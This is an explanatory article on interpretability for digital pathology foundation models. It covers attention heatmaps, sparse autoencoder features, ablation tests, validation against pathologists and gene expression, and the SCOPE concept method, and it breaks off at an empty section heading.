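# Interpreting digital pathology foundation models: breaking slide representations into readable concepts and testing which ones drive predictions

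## How a slide model reaches a prediction and how a concept is tested

In digital pathology, laboratories scan glass slides of tissue at high resolution. Pathologists examine the scans on a screen instead of using a microscope, and computer programs can analyze them too. Many of these programs now build on a pathology foundation model, a large image encoder trained on many slides, mostly without labels, and reused by other groups for many tasks. The encoder turns an image of tissue into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A much smaller model then predicts a cancer type, a grade, a mutation or a patient's survival from the embedding.

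The numbers in an embedding have no labels, so a person can't tell from them whether a correct prediction relies on tumor cells, the tissue around them, or the color cast of one hospital's scanner. To find out, researchers rewrite the embedding in terms of concepts, which are tissue patterns or artifacts that a person can recognize, such as densely packed lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell) or a fold in the section. Then they change one concept and measure the effect on the prediction.

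### From the glass slide to a probability

The process starts with tissue from a biopsy or an operation. A technician cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, mounts it on glass and stains it, usually with hematoxylin, which colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colors most other structures pink. The scanned image reflects how the slide was prepared and scanned as well as the biology. Sections can fold or tear, stains are stronger in some laboratories than in others, and different scanners render the same slide in slightly different colors.

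The scan, or whole-slide image, often has billions of pixels, too many for an image encoder to process at once. Software therefore discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into square tiles, typically 256 by 256 pixels (some papers call them patches). For one dataset in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used tiles of this size at half a micrometer per pixel. Each tile was therefore 128 micrometers wide, enough to fit a few dozen cells or more.

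*A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) describes Prov-GigaPath, a model from Microsoft Research, the University of Washington and the Providence health network. They trained it on about 1.38 billion tiles from 171,189 slides, an average of roughly 8,000 tiles per slide, with as many as 70,121 in a single slide. The training needed no diagnoses. They trained the tile encoder with DINOv2, a method that rewards a network for producing matching outputs from differently cropped views of the same image. Because that objective doesn't involve disease, an embedding can carry a scanner's color cast along with the shape of the cells.

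One slide now has thousands of tile embeddings but only a single label, because nobody has marked which tiles the label came from. Researchers call this setting multiple instance learning. The usual solution is a weighted average whose weights a small network computes, which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, wrote as

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp\{w^\top\tanh(Vh_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{w^\top\tanh(Vh_j)\}}$$

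Here $h_k$ is the embedding of tile $k$, $a_k$ is its attention weight and $s$ is the embedding of the whole slide. The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ are learned in training and together give each tile a score. The exponential makes every score positive. The division makes the weights sum to 1, so a slide with 40,000 tiles and a slide with 400 produce embeddings on the same scale. Shuffling the tiles doesn't change $s$, so this plain form of pooling can't use information about which tiles were next to each other. Some newer models put Transformer or Mamba layers (two architectures for long sequences) before the pooling, so that tile embeddings can influence one another first.

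The last step is a classifier, often a linear layer. It multiplies each entry of $s$ by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the logit $\ell$, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

### What an attention heatmap shows and leaves out

The attention weights require no extra computation and are easy to treat as an explanation. Coloring each tile by its weight and laying the colors over the slide produces an attention heatmap. Ilse and colleagues already recommended the weights for this purpose, writing that in a positive slide, high weights should ideally fall on the tiles responsible for the label.

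A little algebra shows why that can fail. Put the pooling formula into a linear classifier with weights $c$ and bias $\beta$:

$$\ell=\beta+\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,(c^\top h_k)$$

A tile's contribution to the logit is its attention multiplied by its class score $c^\top h_k$, but the heatmap shows only the attention. A tile with attention 0.30 and a class score of −2 appears red even though it lowers the logit by 0.6, while a tile with attention 0.05 and a class score of 8 appears pale even though it raises the logit by 0.4. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) notes that a high attention weight can mark strong evidence for or against a label. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that tiles with low attention can still contribute substantially.

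The color scale also misleads. Researchers commonly rescale each slide's weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives every slide a hottest region even if it has no tumor. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reported strong false positive regions in the attention maps of tumor-free slides. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales weights the same way, but sensibly presents its heatmaps only as qualitative evidence.

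In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test among these works of whether heatmaps are faithful to the model. It covered 60 combinations of ten datasets, two foundation models (UNI2 and Virchow2) and three pooling architectures. They ranked the tiles of a slide by heatmap score, split the ranking into 100 groups and removed the groups one at a time, recomputing the prediction after each removal. They did this once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. If a heatmap tracks the model, the prediction should fall quickly when the top tiles are removed first and slowly when the bottom tiles are removed first, so the area between the two prediction curves measures how faithful the map is. They used a random ordering as the baseline.

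Attention performed much worse than the best methods. The top method, which feeds the model one tile at a time and records the prediction, had a mean rank of 1.8 out of 7 across all settings. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs, came next at 2.1, followed by integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods ranked between 4.4 and 5.9, and their effect sizes were closer to that of a random ordering than to those of the leading methods. Attention was more competitive on classification than on regression or survival, but a published attention map without a removal test is weak evidence about what a slide model uses.

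Even a faithful heatmap gives only a location. A highlighted tile may contain glands, lymphocytes, connective tissue, a certain shade of pink and perhaps the edge of a fold, and any of these could be responsible for the prediction. Gustav and colleagues object that such maps explain single cases without showing which tissue patterns a model encodes in general. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) add in *Symb-xMIL* that heatmaps do not explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. Identifying what in the tile matters requires examining what the embedding encodes.

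### Splitting an embedding into features

Each entry of the embedding responds to several unrelated things, so finding the tiles that make an entry large usually doesn't reveal a single concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses the standard term polysemanticity for a single unit being active in several distinct contexts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, which runs across many units. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps between these directions seldom cause problems because most patterns are absent from most tiles. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same arrangement for embeddings, with each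 concept spread over several dimensions and each dimension helping to represent several concepts.

Being able to predict a concept from an embedding is therefore a weaker result than finding a unit for it. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for cell types in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. A regression can recover a cell type's marker genes from a mixture of many directions even if no single unit tracks that cell type across the tissue. A mixture is harder to use in a test that switches one concept off, because removing it can remove other concepts too.

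A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for the separate directions. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lightly adapted, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

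The input $x$ is the embedding. The vector $z$ lists how active each feature is, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$ below, is the direction that feature $j$ stands for, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The dictionary is much longer than the embedding. Vilars and colleagues make it eight times as long, which gives 20,480 features for the 2,560 numbers of Virchow2. With so much room a network could copy its input and learn nothing, so the training has to force most of $z$ to zero. The older way is a penalty on the sum of the activations:

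$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, the $L_1$ term penalizes activation in proportion to its size, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the $L_1$ penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that this penalty makes activations systematically lower than the true strength of the feature. For example, if a single feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 2.0, minimizing $(2.0-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=2.0-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=0.4$ the activation is 1.8.

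The TopK form drops the penalty and imposes the limit directly:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This removes the shrinkage and lets a researcher choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which works on embeddings from frozen vision models, applies ReLU before the selection so that no activation can be negative. But a fixed $k$ allows a nearly empty tile of fat as many active features as a crowded tumor margin. Vilars and colleagues use a variant that shares the total across a batch of tiles, with an average of 64 active features per tile.

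Neither version guarantees a useful dictionary. Features can go dead, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest model with countermeasures. Separate training runs can also produce different dictionaries. Some methods avoid learning a dictionary by decomposing the embedding over a fixed vocabulary of pathology terms. A feature becomes a concept only once people can agree on what it shows.

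### Changing a concept and keeping the rest

There are two ways to test whether a feature matters to a prediction. Attribution calculates a score for the feature's contribution without changing the input, for example from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the feature. Intervention changes the feature and runs the model again. One intervention, ablation, sets the feature to zero. Another, steering, raises or lowers the feature and measures the response, for example by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the embedding. A counterfactual is the altered slide, tile or embedding, made to see what would change the output.

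Suppose a classifier for cancer works on three concepts in a slide embedding. The lymphocyte activation is 2.0, gland-forming tumor 1.5 and tissue fold 0.5. The weights are −0.4, 1.2 and 0.8, and the bias is −0.9. The logit is

$$(-0.4)(2.0)+(1.2)(1.5)+(0.8)(0.5)-0.9=0.5$$

which is a probability of 0.62. Ablating the fold takes away 0.4 and leaves a logit of 0.1, or 0.52. Ablating the glands takes away 1.8 and leaves −1.3, or 0.21. The classifier depends mainly on the glands, as one would hope, but the fold by itself moves the probability by ten percentage points, and a fold is an accident of the laboratory. This is what researchers call a shortcut, a signal unrelated to disease that a model uses because it happened to correlate with the label in training. At a decision threshold of 0.6, the fold would be the difference between a positive and a negative call.

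The example quietly assumes that the three concepts account for the whole embedding. Real ones never do. The part that the concepts fail to reconstruct is the residual, $e=x-\hat{x}$, and its treatment changes the answer. One way to ablate feature $j$ is to set it to zero and decode, which gives $\hat{x}-z_j d_j$. This throws out the residual along with the feature. The alternative is to subtract the feature's direction from the original embedding:

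$$x'=x-z_j d_j=(\hat{x}-z_j d_j)+e$$

Suppose the residual adds 0.6 to the logit, so that the intact slide has a logit of 1.1, or a probability of 0.75. Zeroing the fold and decoding gives a logit of 0.1, an apparent drop of 1.0 that includes the loss of the residual. Subtracting the fold's direction from $x$ instead gives 0.7, a drop of 0.4, which is the fold's actual contribution. Anyone who decodes should at least compare the result with the prediction from the full reconstruction $\hat{x}$ rather than from $x$. Even then, both inputs lack the residual, and a nonlinear classifier may respond differently without it.

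The residual, the part of an embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, can be large even when the reconstruction looks good. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure that uses zeroed activations as its baseline, yet the language model's error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Tissue embeddings may be easier to reconstruct than GPT-4's activations, but this result is a reason to keep the residual by default.

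In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) keep the residual, which is the part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They encode and decode the embedding, record the residual, change a feature, decode again and add the residual back before running the classifier. Because the decoder is linear, zeroing a feature this way is the same as subtracting its direction, scaled by its activation, from the embedding. In a photograph of a blue jay, lowering a "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

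Keeping the residual can also make an ablation incomplete. If an $L_1$ autoencoder assigns a value of 1.8 to a concept of strength 2.0, the other 0.2 stays in the residual, and subtracting the concept does not remove it. A small effect after such an ablation may partly reflect this incomplete removal.

### Why a calculated score is not enough

In the linear example, attribution and ablation agree exactly. Weight times activation is 1.8 for the glands and 0.4 for the fold, and the logit falls by those amounts when each is ablated, so attribution gives the effect of ablation without a second run of the model.

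A different classifier could treat glands and folds as interchangeable, with a logit of 2 × min(1, glands + fold) − 1.5 that stops rising once their sum reaches 1. For the same slide, the sum is 2.0, which is capped at 1, so the logit is again 0.5.

| Removed from the embedding | Linear classifier: logit (probability) | Capped classifier: logit (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 (0.62) | 0.5 (0.62) |
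| Fold | 0.1 (0.52) | 0.5 (0.62) |
| Glands | −1.3 (0.21) | −0.5 (0.38) |
| Fold and glands | −1.7 (0.15) | −1.5 (0.18) |

The gradient of the capped classifier is zero for both concepts, since a slight change in either leaves the sum above 1. A gradient score would therefore suggest that neither the glands nor the fold matters. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations, and assigns 1.5 to the glands and 0.5 to the fold. Ablation assigns them 1.0 and 0. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Finding out what the model would output without a concept requires removing the concept and running the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly recommends benchmarking relevance propagation against tests that perturb the input.

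Attention makes a slide model nonlinear even when its last layer is linear. If a researcher removes the fold from the tile embeddings, the attention scores, which are computed from those embeddings, also change, and weight moves to other tiles. Removing the fold from the slide embedding after pooling leaves the attention weights unchanged. The two experiments can give different numbers for the same concept on the same slide, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing where in the pipeline the researcher removed the concept.

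The capped classifier also shows how redundancy can mask a dependence. If the fold's activation is raised from 0.5 to 1.0, removing either the glands or the fold alone leaves the logit at 0.5, while removing both drops it to −1.5. Someone who tested one concept at a time would conclude that the classifier uses neither. A milder version occurs when a dictionary splits one pattern over several features, because ablating each feature shows only a fraction of the effect. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that tiles with high attention can also be redundant, and that the tiles outside the attended set may still predict the label. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a prediction doesn't depend on a concept, and related features need testing as a group.

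Larger interventions carry the opposite risk, because removing enough of an embedding will disrupt almost any classifier, whatever the removed features meant. A matched control checks for this by applying an intervention of the same size to randomly chosen features. Most features are inactive on any given slide, and zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, so a fair control uses active features and changes the embedding by a similar distance. If removing the gland features lowers the logit by 1.8 and matched random removals lower it by only 0.1, the effect is specific to the gland features, whereas a random drop of 1.5 would mean the effect is mostly general damage. In the bird experiment, the prediction moved to a sensible neighboring class, which suggests a specific effect, but Stevens and colleagues report no random-feature comparison in their main text.

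### Cause in the model and cause in the disease

A well-controlled ablation shows that a concept in the embedding causes a change in the model's output, but it doesn't show that the corresponding tissue feature causes disease in the patient. In the toy example, the fold raises the predicted probability of cancer, but folding a section doesn't cause cancer. The two kinds of cause are easier to confuse when the concept could plausibly cause the disease.

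Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues studied a model that predicts human papillomavirus (HPV) infection from slides of head and neck cancer. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). For each HPV-positive slide, they took the 10% of tiles with the highest relevance scores, counted the types of cells in them, and grouped the slides by these counts. In one group, the relevant tiles contained many inflammatory cells inside the tumor, a known sign of HPV. In another, the inflammatory cells were outside the tumor, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumors tend to arise in the tonsil and the nearby throat, so the model may have learned to recognize the site.

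Those findings rest on attribution. If an ablation confirmed them by showing that removing tonsil tissue from the embedding lowered the predicted probability of HPV, the model would depend on tonsil tissue even though that tissue doesn't cause the infection. Its predictions could be accurate in a hospital where tumor site and HPV status are correlated, but fail on tonsil tumors without the virus. Conversely, a process that drives the disease may not affect the output, either because it leaves no visible trace or because the model relies on a signal that is easier to learn.

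A third group is harder to judge. Its relevant tiles consisted mostly of tumor cells, and the model classified many of its slides correctly. On pathological inspection, five of the HPV-positive slides in the group showed none of the typical signs of HPV and instead had features of HPV-negative tumors. The model may have learned a tissue pattern that pathologists do not yet recognize, or another shortcut. Interventions on the embedding cannot distinguish these explanations, since either one would move the logit in the same way.

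## Learning concepts without labels and checking that people can read them

Ablating a feature is informative only if researchers know what it represents. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of thousands of features without diagnoses or cell annotations, so the features have no names. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, name it, and check that the name is accurate.

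### Features that follow cell counts

*Interpretability Analysis on a Pathology Foundation Model Reveals Biologically Relevant Embeddings* (Le et al., 2024) is an early attempt from PathAI, a pathology AI company. Le and colleagues examined a small vision transformer encoder (ViT-Small) from a pathology foundation model. One of their two datasets paired tissue images with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at each position in the tissue. They found that the embeddings reflected gene expression as well as the appearance of cells and tissue.

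Le, Shen and colleagues reworked the study for a 2025 workshop as *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*. They tested whether the activations of a sparse autoencoder's features rose and fell with the number of cells of each type. Some features correlated strongly with the count of a single cell type, such as lymphocytes or plasma cells (the immune cells that make antibodies).

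A correlation of this kind has to hold across a range of tiles, so a few striking examples can't produce it. It is less good at distinguishing cell types that occur together, such as lymphocytes and plasma cells, which gather in the same inflamed tissue. If their counts correlate at 0.7 and a feature correlates at 0.8 with lymphocytes, the feature would correlate at about 0.56 with plasma cells (0.7 × 0.8) even if it didn't respond to them at all. A researcher who checked only plasma cells could easily mislabel it as a plasma cell feature.

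The PathAI team also looked for these features in an encoder trained on natural images and did not find them. This control matters because tissue stains are so regular that any decent image encoder might separate purple, crowded tiles from pink, empty ones. The cell-type features also appeared in a dataset from outside the original domain.

The team also traced the representations through the encoder's layers and found that the model eventually became robust to scanner type. That is encouraging, since a feature that changes with the scanner is a poor candidate for a tissue concept. But a robust model can still retain some scanner signal, and even a faint signal can serve as a shortcut. The team concludes that achieving complete monosemanticity, where every feature stands for exactly one thing, needs more work.

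### Whether pathologists see a single pattern

Cell counts cover only countable concepts. For others, such as gland shape or mucus texture, the obvious check is to show a pathologist the tiles that activate a feature and ask whether the tiles share a single pattern.

In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists rate the learned features blind. They used colorectal tissue from the SPIDER dataset and embeddings from UNI, a widely used pathology encoder. The released autoencoder, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, expands UNI's 1,024 numbers into 49,152 features and keeps the 250 most active for each tile. That is about half a percent of the features, but still a lot for a person to read.

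Histoscope ranks features by how selectively they mark one diagnostic class, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high when a feature's strongest activations fall almost entirely on tiles of one class and cover most of that class. The tool also labels features as monosemantic or polysemantic, and the raters' verdicts test those labels.

The pathologists judged 82% of the panels monosemantic. They confirmed all 50 that the tool had labeled monosemantic. They also judged 32 of the 38 it had labeled polysemantic to be monosemantic, mostly because the feature captured a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes. For example, crowded dark nuclei can appear in both a precancerous polyp and a carcinoma, so a feature for them would be poorly selective for either diagnosis but still readable to a pathologist. Discarding features with low class selectivity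 would therefore remove many that pathologists can read.

Across the two groups, 82 of 88 panels (93%) were monosemantic, so the overall figure of 82% evidently includes more than these two groups. It would fit a total of 100 panels if none of the other 12 were judged monosemantic. Either way, these panels cover only about 0.2% of the dictionary, and the result extends to the rest only if the panels were chosen at random.

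The *Histoscope* abstract reports the two pathologists' verdicts but not how often they agreed with each other. A raw agreement rate would need careful interpretation anyway, because two raters who each accepted 93% of panels at random would still agree on about 87% of them. A chance-corrected statistic helps with this. Decoy panels of unrelated tiles also help, because they can reveal whether a rater finds common patterns where there are none. Another option is to use agreement on ordinary material as a baseline, as Gustav and colleagues did when they compared annotators' agreement on computer-generated tissue images with their agreement on real scans.

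### Gene expression as a reference

A pathologist's judgment of a concept is still an opinion about images. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of language models, attributes the limited evidence for autoencoder interpretations partly to the lack of a ground truth for the concepts a model uses. Pathology has one advantage here because laboratories can measure which cells are in the tissue.

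Vilars and colleagues built their benchmark, BioScore, on such measurements. They used 27 tissue sections from 13 organs that laboratories had stained and measured with Xenium, a technique that records the position of each detected RNA transcript. They assembled 52 cell identities from published lists of marker genes, such as MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 for plasma cells. For each tile, they calculated how far the counts of an identity's markers exceeded the expected counts, which gives a map of where those cells are. A pathologist checked that the maps made sense against the stained tissue.

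On the image side, they trained one autoencoder per encoder, without any gene data, and clustered its features into 3,000 groups so that an encoder with a longer dictionary would not get more chances at a match. They then looked for the group $g$ that best follows each identity $s$, using the score

$$Q(g,s)=\rho(g,s)-3\,U(g,s)$$

$$U(g,s)=\Big(\frac{1}{|S'_s|}\sum_{s'\in S'_s}\big[\rho(g,s')-\rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\big]_+^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

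Here $\rho$ is a correlation across tiles, $S'_s$ is the set of other identities measured on the same sections, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. In the earlier example, the product $\rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)$ is 0.56, the correlation that a pure lymphocyte feature would have with plasma cells just because the two cell types occur together. Only correlation above this product counts as impurity. If the feature's correlation with plasma cells were 0.66, and plasma cells were the only other identity, the impurity would be 0.10 and the score would drop from 0.8 to 0.5.

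Without the penalty, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 different groups, because one group for "inflamed tissue" could match several types of immune cell. Adding the penalty raised the number of groups to between 46 and 51.

Averaged across cell types, the eight pathology encoders scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and three encoders trained on natural images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. This gap supports the PathAI result in general, but it was only 0.08 for immune cells, compared with 0.20 for the working cells of organs. For T cells and B cells, the two main kinds of lymphocyte, no pathology encoder had a group that did markedly better than those of the natural-image encoders. For the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas, by contrast, the mean correlation was 0.57 for pathology encoders and 0.09 for natural-image encoders. The PathAI claim that cell-type features are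 unique to a pathology encoder therefore looks too broad for lymphocytes, although the two studies used different measures, and a feature that tracks lymphocyte counts need not track T cells or B cells separately.

Some cell types had no usable feature in any encoder. For mast cells, natural killer cells and two other immune identities, the pathology encoders' best groups reached mean correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to dominate the embedding of a tile 120 micrometers wide. Without a usable mast cell feature to ablate, researchers can't use these dictionaries to test whether a prediction depends on mast cells.

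Even the good matches between feature groups and maps are only approximate. The selected groups reached average correlations of 0.21 to 0.37, compared with 0.33 to 0.54 for a regression trained on the whole embedding to predict the same maps. The groups' correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the benchmark picks the best of 3,000 candidates on the same tiles that it scores. This affects the ranking of encoders less, since every encoder gets the same number of candidates. The ranking agreed well with the ranking by regression (a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order), but on single identities the two methods often ordered the pathology encoders differently.

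### How much a few features can carry

In *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders*, Tamura, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for a single feature that marks tumor by itself, using a method they call SAE-1N. They learned the dictionary of features without labels and used slide labels only to choose from it. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation on every slide, then compared slides with and without tumor using a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its statistical uncertainty. They kept only the top feature out of 2,048.

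They tried it on Camelyon16, 399 lymph node slides used to test detection of breast cancer metastases. With embeddings from CONCH, an encoder trained on pathology images and their captions, the map of the single feature overlapped the annotated tumor with a Dice score of 0.61, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match. Maps from attention-based models scored at most 0.56. On PANDA, a prostate dataset, the feature scored 0.57 on slides from both contributing hospitals together, just below the best attention model's 0.58.

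The comparison is slightly unfair because attention only needs to find enough tumor to classify the slide correctly, not all of it. The score also measures how well the feature finds tumor *tiles*, so it doesn't show that one feature can replace a slide classifier. But the design is a good test of whether the feature's name is accurate. The researchers chose the feature by its single strongest tile on each slide and then scored it over the whole slide, so a feature that matched tumor only in its strongest tiles would have scored badly.

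The same method failed on UNI, where the chosen feature did not separate tumor tiles from normal ones. UNI clearly encodes the tumor, because slide classifiers using its embeddings were excellent. One that takes the maximum over tiles had a median area under the ROC curve of 0.9988. Tamura and colleagues suggest that CONCH's training on captions gathers such information into cleaner directions. The t-test may also have picked a poor feature, since the pathologists in the *Histoscope* study found many readable features in UNI embeddings of colorectal tissue.

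A larger experiment in radiology included a control that pathology studies could copy. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images. They used two encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, and as a control, an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. In classifying anatomy, ten features recovered 87.8% of the full embedding's performance for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

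Those percentages are less impressive than they sound because they are shares of the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The full BiomedParse embedding scored 0.907, so if the share is a plain ratio, guessing would already recover 55% of it. On the same assumption, ten features score about 0.80, which is 73% of the distance from chance to the full embedding. The corresponding figure for DINOv3 is 61%. That is still a lot for ten features, but the remaining gap would matter in a diagnosis, and the dataset contains only normal anatomy.

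A dictionary can reconstruct an embedding well and still contain almost nothing of medical interest. Autoencoders trained on the random encoder's embeddings explained up to 91.5% of the variance, close to the 94.1% of the best BiomedParse autoencoder, but classification from the random encoder reached only 0.61 to 0.65.

Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently a feature's ten strongest images show the same few organs. Depending on the autoencoder's settings, features scored 0.04 to 0.20 for a network with random weights, 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3 and 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse. By this measure, the worst BiomedParse dictionaries were no more readable than those of an untrained network. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals*, a researcher's blog post on autoencoders for pathology models, uses the term "neural pareidolia" for the danger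 of seeing concepts that aren't there, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

### What the strongest images leave out

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. In the BiomedParse dictionary that Wesp and colleagues selected, a typical feature at the coarsest level was active on roughly 40,000 images, so the ten images that activated it most strongly are 0.025% of the total. At the finest level, a typical feature was active on about 1,200 images, so the top ten are 0.8%.

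The tiles that activate a feature most strongly can show something different from the other tiles it is active on. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tiles. On 100 of them its activation is 5, and all 100 show plasma cells. On the other 9,900 its activation is 0.5, and these tiles show slightly blurred nuclei. Pathologists shown the top 20 tiles would see only plasma cells and agree on the name. But the blurred tiles supply 4,950 of the 5,450 units of total activation, or 91%. On a slide without plasma cells, ablating the "plasma cell" feature would remove only the signal for blur, and a change in the prediction would look like evidence about immune cells.

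Automated naming has the same weakness. Wesp and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each of 100 features per encoder from five of the 20 images that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then saw the same five images and tried to pick the correct description from a list of five. It succeeded for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with an expected 20 from guessing. This shows that most of the descriptions fit those images and are specific enough to be told apart from the others. A harder test would ask the second model to use the description to predict how strongly the feature activates on new images, including some that activate it weakly or not at all.

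Sampling tiles from several levels of activation would reveal the blur in the example. Comparing a feature with a measured map over every tile also helps, though less than one might expect. Vilars and colleagues chose a correlation that gives extra weight to hotspots, because the rank-based alternative favored groups that were mildly active over much of the tissue. Their choice is reasonable for finding a feature for a cell type, but it means a feature can score well despite a lot of weak activity elsewhere.

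### A readable feature may do nothing

A feature that passes all of these checks, and represents plasma cells at every level of activation, may still have no influence on a given prediction. In a linear classifier with weights $c$, ablating feature $j$, with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, lowers the logit by $z_j\,(c^\top d_j)$. This is zero if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the weights, regardless of how strongly the feature activates or how many pathologists agree on its name. The encoder learned to represent plasma cells before the classifier was trained, and a classifier for tumor grade may not use that feature.

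Correlations with cell counts and the BioScore matches describe the encoder's embeddings, not how any particular diagnostic classifier uses them. SAE-1N comes closer to this because it uses slide labels to select the feature, but an attention model trained on the same embeddings could recognize tumor by other directions. The ten features in the radiology study are *sufficient* for a fair amount of performance when a classifier has only those features, but a classifier with the whole embedding might rely on hundreds of others. More readable features can also be less useful for prediction, as the DINOv3 dictionary that Wesp and colleagues selected ranked first of 32 for monosemanticity but eleventh for performance.

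An autoencoder can also lack a feature for a variable that is well defined in the real world. The blog post describes a pathology classifier that relied partly on such a variable, which was known to be spurious. No autoencoder feature correlated with it, so there was no feature to switch off.

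## SCOPE: describing a slide classifier in pathology terms

SCOPE expresses an embedding as a mixture of terms from a fixed pathology list. Each component therefore has a name from the start, whereas researchers using a sparse autoencoder have to name the features after learning them. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses SCOPE to describe in one to three sentences what a trained slide classifier associates with each class.

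### A vocabulary from teaching videos

The terms come from Quilt-1M, a collection of about a million image-caption pairs from educational videos in which pathologists name what they see. Lazard and colleagues extracted the noun phrases from the captions, merged variants and near-duplicates, and used a language model to remove diagnoses and anything a person couldn't see in a tile. This kept "signet ring cell" but removed "carcinoma" and "lymphoma", since repeating the class label doesn't explain a prediction. They kept the most frequent tenth, 989 terms.

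To compare a term with a tile, SCOPE needs vectors for both in the same space. It gets them from PathGen-CLIP-L, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training moves each tile's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. In *PathGen-1.6M*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the model on 1.6 million captions that language models wrote for tiles from about 7,300 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor slides and clinical data. They then trained it further on 700,000 older image-caption pairs, 400,000 of them from Quilt-1M.

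To turn a vector into a mixture of terms, SCOPE uses SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, developed for ordinary photographs. It solves

$$\min_{u\ge 0}\ \Big\lVert x-\sum_{j=1}^{989}u_j t_j\Big\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{989}u_j$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $t_j$ is the vector of term $j$ and $u_j$ is the weight of that term. The loss is nearly the same as that of the older autoencoders with an $L_1$ penalty. But here the directions $t_j$ are fixed, and a solver finds the weights afresh for each embedding. Lazard and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that about 25 terms have a weight above zero.

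The weights can't be negative. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the negative of a concept usually means nothing; "tiger", for example, has no opposite. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so a sum of term vectors with positive weights can't get close to an image vector. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average term vector from the terms, then rescales every vector to length 1.

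### From a slide embedding to contributions

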